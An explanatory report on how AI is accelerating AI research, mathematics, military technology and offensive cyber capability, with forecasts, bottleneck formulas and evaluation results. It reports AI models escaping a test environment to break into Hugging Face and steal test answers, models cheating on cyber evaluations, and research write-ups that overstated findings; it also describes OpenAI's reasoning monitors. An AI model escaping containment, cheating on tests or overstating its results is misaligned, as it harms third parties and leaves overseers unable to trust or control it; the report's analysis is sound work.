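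In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, and Claude's share may level off as it moves from the easiest work to the hardest.

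The 26 percent also can't account for a tenfold uplift. If Claude did that share with no human effort and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. To reach tenfold, people would have to do the other 74 percent about seven times as fast. Most of any large uplift must therefore come from AI helping people with work they still lead.

### Trials of AI doing the research itself

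AI systems do much worse without human direction. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the problem.

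The standard was hard to meet, because Epoch chose a method that had worked, and most human researchers who tried to invent something as good would also have failed. The overstated write-ups are in some ways more worrying than the low scores, because a laboratory that ran thousands of such projects would have to work out which reports to believe.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that agents can do competent engineering and still produce unacceptable research.

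METR found similar limits inside Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". AI could still speed up research substantially despite these failures. A person who chooses ten sensible experiments and has AI run them all in a day may get through weeks of work, even if the AI would have chosen badly. The trials are better evidence about Anthropic's staff route, which requires models to replace the researchers, than about its pace route.

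### Whether acceleration compounds or fades

Some governments could manage a doubled pace of AI research if it rose no further. Alarmingly, each generation of models could speed up work on the next, raising the speedup from two times to four and then ten. Cotra calls the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year naive, but she takes it seriously.

Acceleration compounds if each improvement speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one. In a hypothetical company, AI does all the research labour, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of that labour. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the company gets no new chips, each doubling makes research about 1.41 times as fast. The first doubling takes the company 12 months, and the time for later ones depends on how much more research each requires.

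| Doubling of efficiency | Each takes 20 percent more research than the last | Each takes 60 percent more research than the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.2 months | 13.6 months |
| Third | 8.6 months | 15.4 months |
| Fourth | 7.3 months | 17.4 months |

In this example, research keeps accelerating below a threshold of 41 percent until something else limits it. Above that threshold, research slows down even though the AI is still improving.

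Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the data favour acceleration because AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has had to grow. In its model, the gains from AI improving AI are large enough to overcome diminishing returns, and the first systems to fully automate AI development could create dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. However, developers' stocks of chips were growing quickly during the years the data cover. Some of the improvement attributed to research effort may have come from bigger experiments, and a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't repeat that gain.

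Experiments could therefore become the main constraint. Brinsa points out that even when AI cuts preparation to a few hours, researchers may still have to wait for a training run to get a result, and that ten quick experiments can all fail. But compute is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year and calculates that this alone raises the total input to research by about 1.6 times a year. Part of that growth only offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, as it did before AI contributed much. But if chips remain plentiful, the company in the table could keep accelerating even when each doubling takes 60 percent more research.

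Tasks that AI can't do also limit the speed-up. If work that AI can't speed up accounts for a fifth of the time research took before AI, the labour uplift can never exceed five, however good the AI becomes. Under the same assumptions as before, the pace multiplier then stops at about 1.6. Conversely, if AI alone has doubled the pace, such work accounts for no more than a ninth of the original time. If METR's central estimate is right, then, AI can speed up most research work, even though it is bad at choosing what to study. Both can be true because choosing a direction may take little time, and researchers can make up for a poor choice by testing more ideas.

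*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding deserves some weight because METR had seen Anthropic's internal forecasts. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and new bottlenecks may appear only after researchers have removed the old ones.

A sceptic can accept that AI has helped a great deal and still expect the effect to level off. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a labour uplift that grows every month may only hold the pace multiplier at two. Staff would accurately report that AI was making them faster all the time, while the index would show a straight line. The pace of progress across several generations of models is therefore a better test of compounding than employees' impressions. A rise in the multiplier from two to three would support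 Cotra and Forethought, while a multiplier that stayed near two despite better models and more chips would support the sceptic.

### Anthropic's declaration

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. The company's private estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic warned in its prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research.

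On 10 November, in a further amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The day before, it had published a document on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

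METR's findings don't clearly show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, though Cotra thinks they do, without any need for a forecast. Anthropic compares its progress with the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, while METR compares it with an average that includes Anthropic's slow period. Anthropic's progress could therefore be twice as fast as METR's baseline but less than twice as fast as its own.

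Anthropic relied on the pace route, which allows for expected progress, so it didn't have to wait for proof that the pace had doubled. Its declaration therefore doesn't show that the pace has already doubled or that AI has replaced its researchers. Companies also have legal reasons to disclose risks to investors early, so a declaration in a prospectus may come sooner than one in a scientific paper would. Anthropic's forecast should become easier to test with its next few models. If the forecast is right, they should gain about as much in a year as earlier ones gained in two, on tasks that leave current models room to improve.

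## Estimating effects on science and military technology

AI researchers do almost all their work on computers, but most other sciences also require physical work, such as growing cells, melting alloys or firing prototypes. To judge what a million copies of expert-level AI would do for drug development or submarine detection, an analyst has to estimate how much of the work is thinking and how long the rest takes.

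### The bottleneck formula

Amdahl's law, which limits teams of agents, also limits research projects. Suppose cognitive work takes up a share *c* of a project's time, and AI makes that work *k* times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project runs faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − *c*) + *c* ÷ *k*)

A ten-year project might spend six years on cognitive work, such as reading, design and analysis, and four years on building and testing. If AI makes the cognitive work ten times faster, those six years shrink to about seven months and the project takes 4.6 years, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the cognitive work took no time, building and testing would still take four years, so the project could be at most 2.5 times faster.

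Beyond that point, AI helps more by reducing the amount of building and testing. If better-chosen experiments halved the remaining four years, the project would take 2.6 years and run 3.8 times faster. Faster simulation can also replace some tests. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) cite FourCastNet, an AI weather model reported to run 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. They calculate that faster chips alone would not have provided that speedup until 2045. Weapons designers depend on similarly complex physics simulations.

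Analysts should measure *c* in elapsed time, not hours worked. A chemist who writes up last month's results while the furnace runs won't finish any sooner if AI does the writing.

The formula also leaves out delays before a project begins. Generous and colleagues cite a study by Sourati and Evans of important discoveries in materials science. When the researchers who knew the necessary ideas were several professional contacts apart, discovery slowed by more than 50 percent on average, and sometimes by more than a decade. A model trained on all of these researchers' work could remove that delay even where experiments are slow.

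### Sorting fields by their bottlenecks

The table applies the formula to five fields, assuming cognitive work becomes ten times faster. The shares are invented, and an analyst would replace them with shares taken from the records of real projects.

| Field | Work outside the computer | Cognitive share | Speedup | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Almost none | 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| Algorithms | Tests on real machines and data | 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
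| Materials | Making and testing samples | 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| Biology and medicine | Cell cultures, animal studies and clinical trials | 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| Weapons engineering | Prototypes, range tests and production lines | 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Pruet and colleagues list military advances that could upset deterrence, and these fall all along the scale, not just in the bottom row. Code-breaking is close to pure mathematics. Developing coatings that absorb radar, or denser batteries that keep drones in the air longer, requires a materials laboratory. New ways of finding submarines have to be tested at sea.

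The cost of checking an idea also matters. Generous and colleagues imagine six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year for factorisation (splitting a large number into primes, which would break some codes), at a cost of about $1.4 million. They estimate that an AI system could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each AI idea costs 30 cents, so the same money would buy as many expected successes even if each AI idea were almost five million times less likely to succeed than the human team's.

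This argument works for factorisation because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors. Generous and colleagues also apply it to undersea detection and shaped charges (explosives that concentrate their force in one direction), where it is weaker. A simulation can screen such designs cheaply, but it will contain errors, and an AI system that tries a million designs is likely to find some that work only because of those errors. Somebody still has to test the best candidates on a range or at sea. More attempts also don't help if the system has no chance of finding the answer.

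### Mathematics and algorithms

The strongest evidence of 2026 comes from the top of the table. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He developed the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the code compiled, that its final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. One of these programs took less than half an hour, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

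Understanding the proof takes much longer. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, that Alpöge found it unreadable, and that he is still absorbing the mathematics behind it. A laboratory can use such a proof immediately if it only needs to know whether a statement is true, but understanding the proof becomes a bottleneck if it wants to build on the ideas.

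On 2 December, Anthropic published a negative answer to the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule, such as a rotation or a stretch, that moves the points of a space. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear operator maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Hilbert spaces are central to mathematical physics. In a five-page paper, Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

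*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that on 5 November Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a related, more modest problem, and had the counterexample nine days later. It also describes two earlier human attempts, both of which reached the opposite answer. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 and withdrew it after a gap came to light within days. Per Enflo posted another in 2023, which other mathematicians never validated.

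A computer check settles most doubts about whether a proof is correct, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, as Anthropic acknowledges in its files. Go Check Yourself examined the statement for *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), and also rebuilt the proof and ran it through three checkers.

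Some results overturned what specialists believed. OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows roughly as *n* to the power of 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. OpenAI also produced an algorithm that multiplies *n*-digit binary numbers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, a bound that specialists widely thought was the best possible. The mathematician David Harvey had not checked most of the details but found the result plausible, and in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) he concludes that an automated system can now solve hard mathematical problems "far better than any human".

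*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues part of OpenAI's October release, repeats the company's warning that the papers are at different stages of verification and that some without a formal proof "could have issues". Analysts who count AI discoveries should therefore count the verified ones separately.

### From a theorem to a faster machine

OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform shows that a major theorem may change little in practice. The transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and medical scanners, phones and audio software depend on it. Since 1965, the standard method has taken about *n* log *n* operations for *n* samples. In October, OpenAI reduced the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, that saves about three operations in every ten trillion, even if the new method has no extra overhead. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls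 the result amazing and of "absolutely no practical value, for now".

Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved that the true minimum is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, Maier (2026) explains that this result applies to a standard theoretical model that counts weighted sums and ignores the time spent moving data. For a signal of a million samples, log *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method could be at most four to five times faster. Real machines spend much of their time moving data, and the method may have large overheads, so Maier expects scanners and software libraries to keep using the FFT.

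Analysts should record a theorem separately from its practical effect. Code-breaking is the main exception, because a mathematical advance there can do harm without a factory or a trial. AI has already found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

### Biology and materials

In biology, better designs reduce the number of laboratory tests but don't eliminate them. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI system designs proteins to attach to a molecule involved in a disease, and each design has an independent 10 percent chance of binding. A laboratory that tests 22 designs then has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. With a 1 percent success rate, it would need to test about 230 for the same chance. Fewer tests save money, but they may save little time if the laboratory can run all 230 at once. A protein that binds must still be shown to be safe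 and effective in patients before it can become a drug. A tenfold rise in the success rate could therefore shorten the whole project only slightly.

AI systems have already produced large improvements in single steps of research. Generous and colleagues note that accuracy in predicting the shapes of the hardest proteins rose from 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved within a few years. But if predicting shapes takes up 5 percent of the time in a drug project, even an instant prediction makes the project only 1.05 times faster.

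Their materials example needs a similar discount. An AI system identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year. These are mostly computer predictions, and a chemist still has to make each promising compound and test whether it is useful, so materials science has not advanced by 160 years. Generous and colleagues also chose these cases because they were successes, so the average across them would overstate AI's effect on science as a whole.

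### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known case for a general acceleration is Forethought's paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The supply of AI research labour grows far faster than the human research workforce, so once AI can do the same work as human researchers, the world's total research effort would start to grow at an unprecedented rate. Microsoft's chief executive has set a similar goal of compressing 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25.

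Both ambitions require an average pace multiplier of ten. Under the bottleneck formula, a field can reach that only if the steps AI can't speed up take less than a tenth of the original time. Of the five fields in the table above, only mathematics and, at the very limit, algorithms could reach it.

An optimist can reject the formula's assumption that the experiments stay the same, because scientists with abundant AI labour could choose experiments better, learn more from each one and replace some with simulations. The Cobb-Douglas function used for AI research allows for this by letting thinking and experiments partly replace each other. The table compares the two approaches when thinking's share, or weight, is 60 percent and the supply of experiments is fixed.

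| Increase in cognitive work | Bottleneck formula | Cobb-Douglas function |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 times faster | 4 times faster |
| 46 times | 2.4 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 times faster | 63 times faster |

Much of the disagreement over whether AI could deliver a century of progress in a decade is about which column is closer to the truth. The answer probably differs between fields. A materials laboratory may be able to skip most of its samples if predictions are good enough, but a trial that checks whether a vaccine protects people for five years takes five years. An analyst can find evidence by tracking how many experiments laboratories run for each useful result. If the number falls sharply as they adopt AI, the Cobb-Douglas column deserves more weight.

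In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI dispute the focus on research. They argue that formal research contributes less to economic growth than people assume, and that research jobs require so many different skills that AI able to take them over could already do much of the other work in the economy. The mathematical results of 2026 are partial evidence against the second claim, since models solved famous problems while still doing everyday office work less well than an ordinary employee. They don't refute it, because solving a problem that somebody else has posed is only part of a researcher's job.

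Their argument also concerns economic value, which is a poor measure of military importance. A sensor that could find submarines would add little to a country's national income. For a security analyst, broad automation matters mainly because it could supply the technicians, robots and factories that turn discoveries into equipment. A country that automated its laboratories but not its shipyards could have many designs it couldn't build.

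Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). Pruet and colleagues quote their warning that AI may let researchers make "better predictions from incorrect theories" and so keep those theories longer. Astronomers who believed the Sun went round the Earth could improve their predictions by adding circles to the planets' paths, and each improvement made the theory harder to abandon. An AI system trained to predict the results of experiments might help a field prolong an incorrect theory in the same way.

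In mathematics, AI has so far overturned common beliefs about multiplying matrices and whole numbers rather than reinforcing them. But a proof checker's result doesn't depend on what specialists believe. In biology or materials science, the training data and often the reviewers are shaped by existing theory, so the danger that AI will reinforce that theory is more serious. Better predictions alone are weak evidence of scientific progress. Analysts should also look for new effects, and for devices that work where the old theory predicted they would fail.

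Pruet and colleagues thought in February 2026 that the case for acceleration was getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of AI's effect on science. Most results since then have come from mathematics, where the bottleneck formula predicts the largest gains. They provide little evidence on whether a laboratory science can double its pace.

### Undersea sensing and the Columbia class

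Pruet and colleagues use submarine detection to show what a large acceleration would mean for defence. They imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress and reached the level otherwise expected in 2130.

The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and are hard to attack because they are hard to find. Generous and colleagues report that construction of the first began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. In the scenario, before the last of the twelve first deploys, science is already fifty years beyond the level expected when the class retires, which the scenario implies will be in about 2080.

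A smaller acceleration would also matter. The table shows when undersea sensing would reach the level otherwise expected in 2080 if the faster pace began in 2030.

| Pace multiplier | Year |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2072 |
| 2 | 2055 |
| 2.5 | 2050 |
| 5 | 2040 |
| 10 | 2035 |

Tenfold progress looks unlikely for the whole task of detecting submarines. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it, and researchers already use AI to pick out these faint signals from noise and to combine different kinds of measurement. Sensors made from superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, are exceptionally sensitive but need extreme cold. AI might find a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, although Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough. Engineers would then have to manufacture it, build sensors, test them at sea and spread them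 over a large area of ocean. If all this would normally take 20 years, a tenfold speedup would leave two years for all of it, including the sea trials.

Better software for existing sensors could arrive much sooner than new sensors, because it needs no new material. A navy should therefore estimate separately how fast AI could improve the sensors its rivals already have and how fast it could help them develop new ones.

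Faster research also doesn't guarantee that submarines become easy to find. A century of work may show that the signal is too weak at useful distances, and submarine designers can use AI too. Even if detection improves, the threat to a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons also depends on its other forces.

### When research outruns procurement

Generous and colleagues describe defence planning as relying on science and weapons programmes advancing at the same pace. AI could speed up science while weapons programmes remain as slow as before. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

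A usable threshold follows from comparing the clocks for one system at a time. Research outruns procurement when a rival could field a technology that defeats the system before the owner could field a remedy. Suppose that both sides start today. At the old pace, the rival's scientists would need *F* years to develop the technology. The rival then needs *P* years to build and deploy it, and the owner needs *R* years to replace or modify the system. If AI speeds up only the science, by a factor of *m*, the rival gets there first when *F* ÷ *m* + *P* is less than *R*. The threshold is therefore:

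*m* = *F* ÷ (*R* − *P*)

The figures below are invented, apart from the decade for warheads.

| System and threat | *F* | *P* | *R* | Threshold for *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines against a new ocean sensor network | 50 years | 8 years | 20 years | 4.2 |
| Warheads against a new missile defence | 30 years | 5 years | 10 years | 6 |
| Encrypted communications against code-breaking | 20 years | 0 | 10 years | 2 |
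| Drones against a new jammer | 2 years | 6 months | 9 months | 8 |

Encrypted communications have the lowest threshold because a code-breaker has almost nothing to build. The drones have the highest because their owner can change them within months. If the rival takes at least as long to deploy its technology as the owner takes to respond, and the owner starts in time, even the fastest research won't cross the threshold.

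An owner that waits for proof of a discovery gives up the *F* ÷ *m* years of warning and is too late whenever *P* is shorter than *R*. Proof may never come, because a rival would try to keep the discovery secret. Generous and colleagues want the American national laboratories to run large numbers of AI agents on military problems themselves, to learn what others might find. They guess that adversaries will soon generate and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs a week. Most would fail their first physical test, so "candidates" would be a better word. The laboratories would also benefit from the spending that Generous and colleagues recommend. Jason Pruet co-wrote both their paper and OpenAI's submarine scenario, so the two shouldn't count as independent warnings.

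To estimate *m*, an analyst can collect dated forecasts from before AI contributed much to a field, such as the long-range forecasts of military technology from NATO's Science and Technology Organization, and compare them with what happens. If milestones that specialists expected to take ten years arrive in four, the multiplier is 2.5. A single milestone isn't enough, because experts make large errors. After OpenAI's October results, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that humans and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, but Alpöge released his proof in November. The analyst should use many milestones, fix the list in advance, and include some from fields where AI has helped little, to estimate how much the forecasts were too cautious.

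Besides monitoring research, the equipment's owner can raise a threshold of this form by replacing equipment faster. If the navy in the table could replace vulnerable equipment in 14 years instead of 20, research would have to move 8.3 times as fast as before, rather than 4.2 times, to outpace the replacement.

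## Assessing offensive cyber capability

Cyberattacks require no factories or sea trials, so a better AI model can change cyber operations within weeks. Attackers look for vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone misuse software, and write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. The most prized vulnerability is a zero-day, which is still unknown to the people who could fix it. Defenders search for the same flaws to repair them. A model that is good at finding them therefore helps both sides, and an analyst has to judge how it changes the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given effort achieves more in attack or in defence.

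### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, one of which is High. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating both the search for useful vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits.

A model can also reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is to find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them, with suitable tools but no human help. A hardened system is one whose owners have deliberately made it difficult to break into. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

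OpenAI's High threshold is mainly about the volume of attacks, while its Critical threshold is about what one attacker can do alone. Copies of a High model might break into thousands of poorly protected hospitals but never into a well-protected power company. A single copy of a Critical model might get into the power company, even if its user had no particular skill. OpenAI fears that one person acting alone with a Critical model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

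The Critical definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", how well protected a hardened system must be, or whether a model has to show exploits at every level of severity, and these questions became urgent in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased system. The models got out of a locked-down test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test.

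*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several specialists thought this met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said a plain reading of the definition supported them, since the models had worked independently over a weekend and used several zero-days. But he also thought this could be disputed, because the flaws they used may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer questions about the rating. It evidently didn't accept the specialists' reading, since in August it gave Sol's rating as High, and in September it described a different model as the first it had designated Critical.

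The incident is strong evidence of autonomy, because nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. It is weaker evidence about "many hardened systems", since it involved OpenAI's own test environment and one other company. The incident also weakened an argument OpenAI made in February. Critics had accused the company of skipping safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do.

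According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, and it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. This offers little reassurance, because developers often test a model's most dangerous abilities with those safeguards switched off.

### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model that played no part in the Hugging Face incident, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it worked as an agent. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring required extra compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored.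 The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, announced the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The rating didn't prevent a release because OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards adequate, but the company initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

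The evidence for the rating varies in quality. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for 41 known flaws in one part of a web browser. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled another and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and found two zero-days during the test.

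OpenAI's experts also gave Astra real products to attack in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had up to 64 helper agents and the products' source code. After 29 hours it had broken through a browser's protections, but the experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some of the usual defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

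The company Irregular tested Astra independently, and the table combines its results with two of OpenAI's own tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking current, real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
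| Long attacks with many stages (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses 226 challenges with no planted flaws, so a model may have to discover something new. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. The hard challenges were apparently no harder for it than the medium ones, which suggests people are poor at predicting what a model will find difficult. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

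That seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser and operating-system results. The difference may lie in the targets, or in how much time and help Astra had. OpenAI has described successes against two hardened products, which might not count as "many" on a strict reading. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which is sensible for a threshold meant to trigger precautions, but the rating doesn't show that Astra can break into any system its user chooses.

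### Claude Mythos and the government tests

Anthropic had faced a similar decision five months earlier. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June with a modest improvement. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 and its sister model, Fable 5.1, as its strongest releases yet in cybersecurity.

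The most informative public test of Mythos Preview came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal protected data from an internal database, which takes 32 steps across many machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can measure partial progress.

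AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack in The Last Ones, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later also completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. With so few attempts, the newer version's improvement from three completions to six could be luck, but its success on the second simulation makes that less likely.

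AISI also uses shorter tasks to estimate a cyber time horizon at 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. But only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could no longer measure that model's limit. AISI's *Blog* also reports that models cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations, so a score may overstate a model's skill unless somebody has checked how the model got it.

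Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes this lead mainly to the model being better at writing exploits. It is less clear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May, but Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free model use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program whose maintainers had already tried other AI tools.

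Sceptics could also cite Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026), in which early users described how much human direction these models needed. OpenAI's September tests, in which experts could not direct Astra at all, suggest that this objection is weakening.

### From a test range to a defended network

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and a model can set off any number of alarms without penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in, but AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

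A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model would complete a 32-step attack 60 percent of the time if unopposed, and defenders have a fixed, independent chance of stopping it at each step. Suppose also that a full attempt uses 100 million tokens, which cost $500 at a hypothetical average price of $5 per million. If every step costs the same, an attack stopped halfway costs $250.

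| Chance that defenders stop the attack at each step | Attempts that succeed | Token cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | $830 |
| 2% | 31% | $1,200 |
| 5% | 12% | $2,200 |
| 10% | 2% | $7,300 |

Even mediocre monitoring gives a lot of protection against attacks that need many steps. Astra improved on Sol in every kind of test Irregular ran except evasion, where it hardly improved. Evasion is probably the skill that matters most on a monitored network, so forecasts based on undefended ranges may exaggerate how much the threat to organisations with good security teams is growing.

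Evaluators could directly measure how defenders affect an attack by running the same attack with and without them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which AI agents defend some of the networks. Using AI defenders also allows for the possibility that defenders will improve as fast as attackers. AISI plans to add active defences to its own ranges.

### Cost and the number of attackers

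A 2 percent success rate should worry a health minister more than the security chief of one hospital, because an attacker who spends about $150,000 on a thousand hospitals would get into about twenty of them. Falling costs also make smaller organisations worth attacking. A criminal who expects a $5,000 ransom from a small clinic has no financial reason to attack it if a break-in costs $7,300, but does if it costs $1,200. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of Sol's at the same price per token, which would make many more organisations worth attacking.

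Zero-days have so far been scarce, and an attacker who uses one risks losing it, because defenders who notice the attack can fix the flaw for everyone. If a model can supply replacements cheaply, attackers have less reason to save zero-days for important targets.

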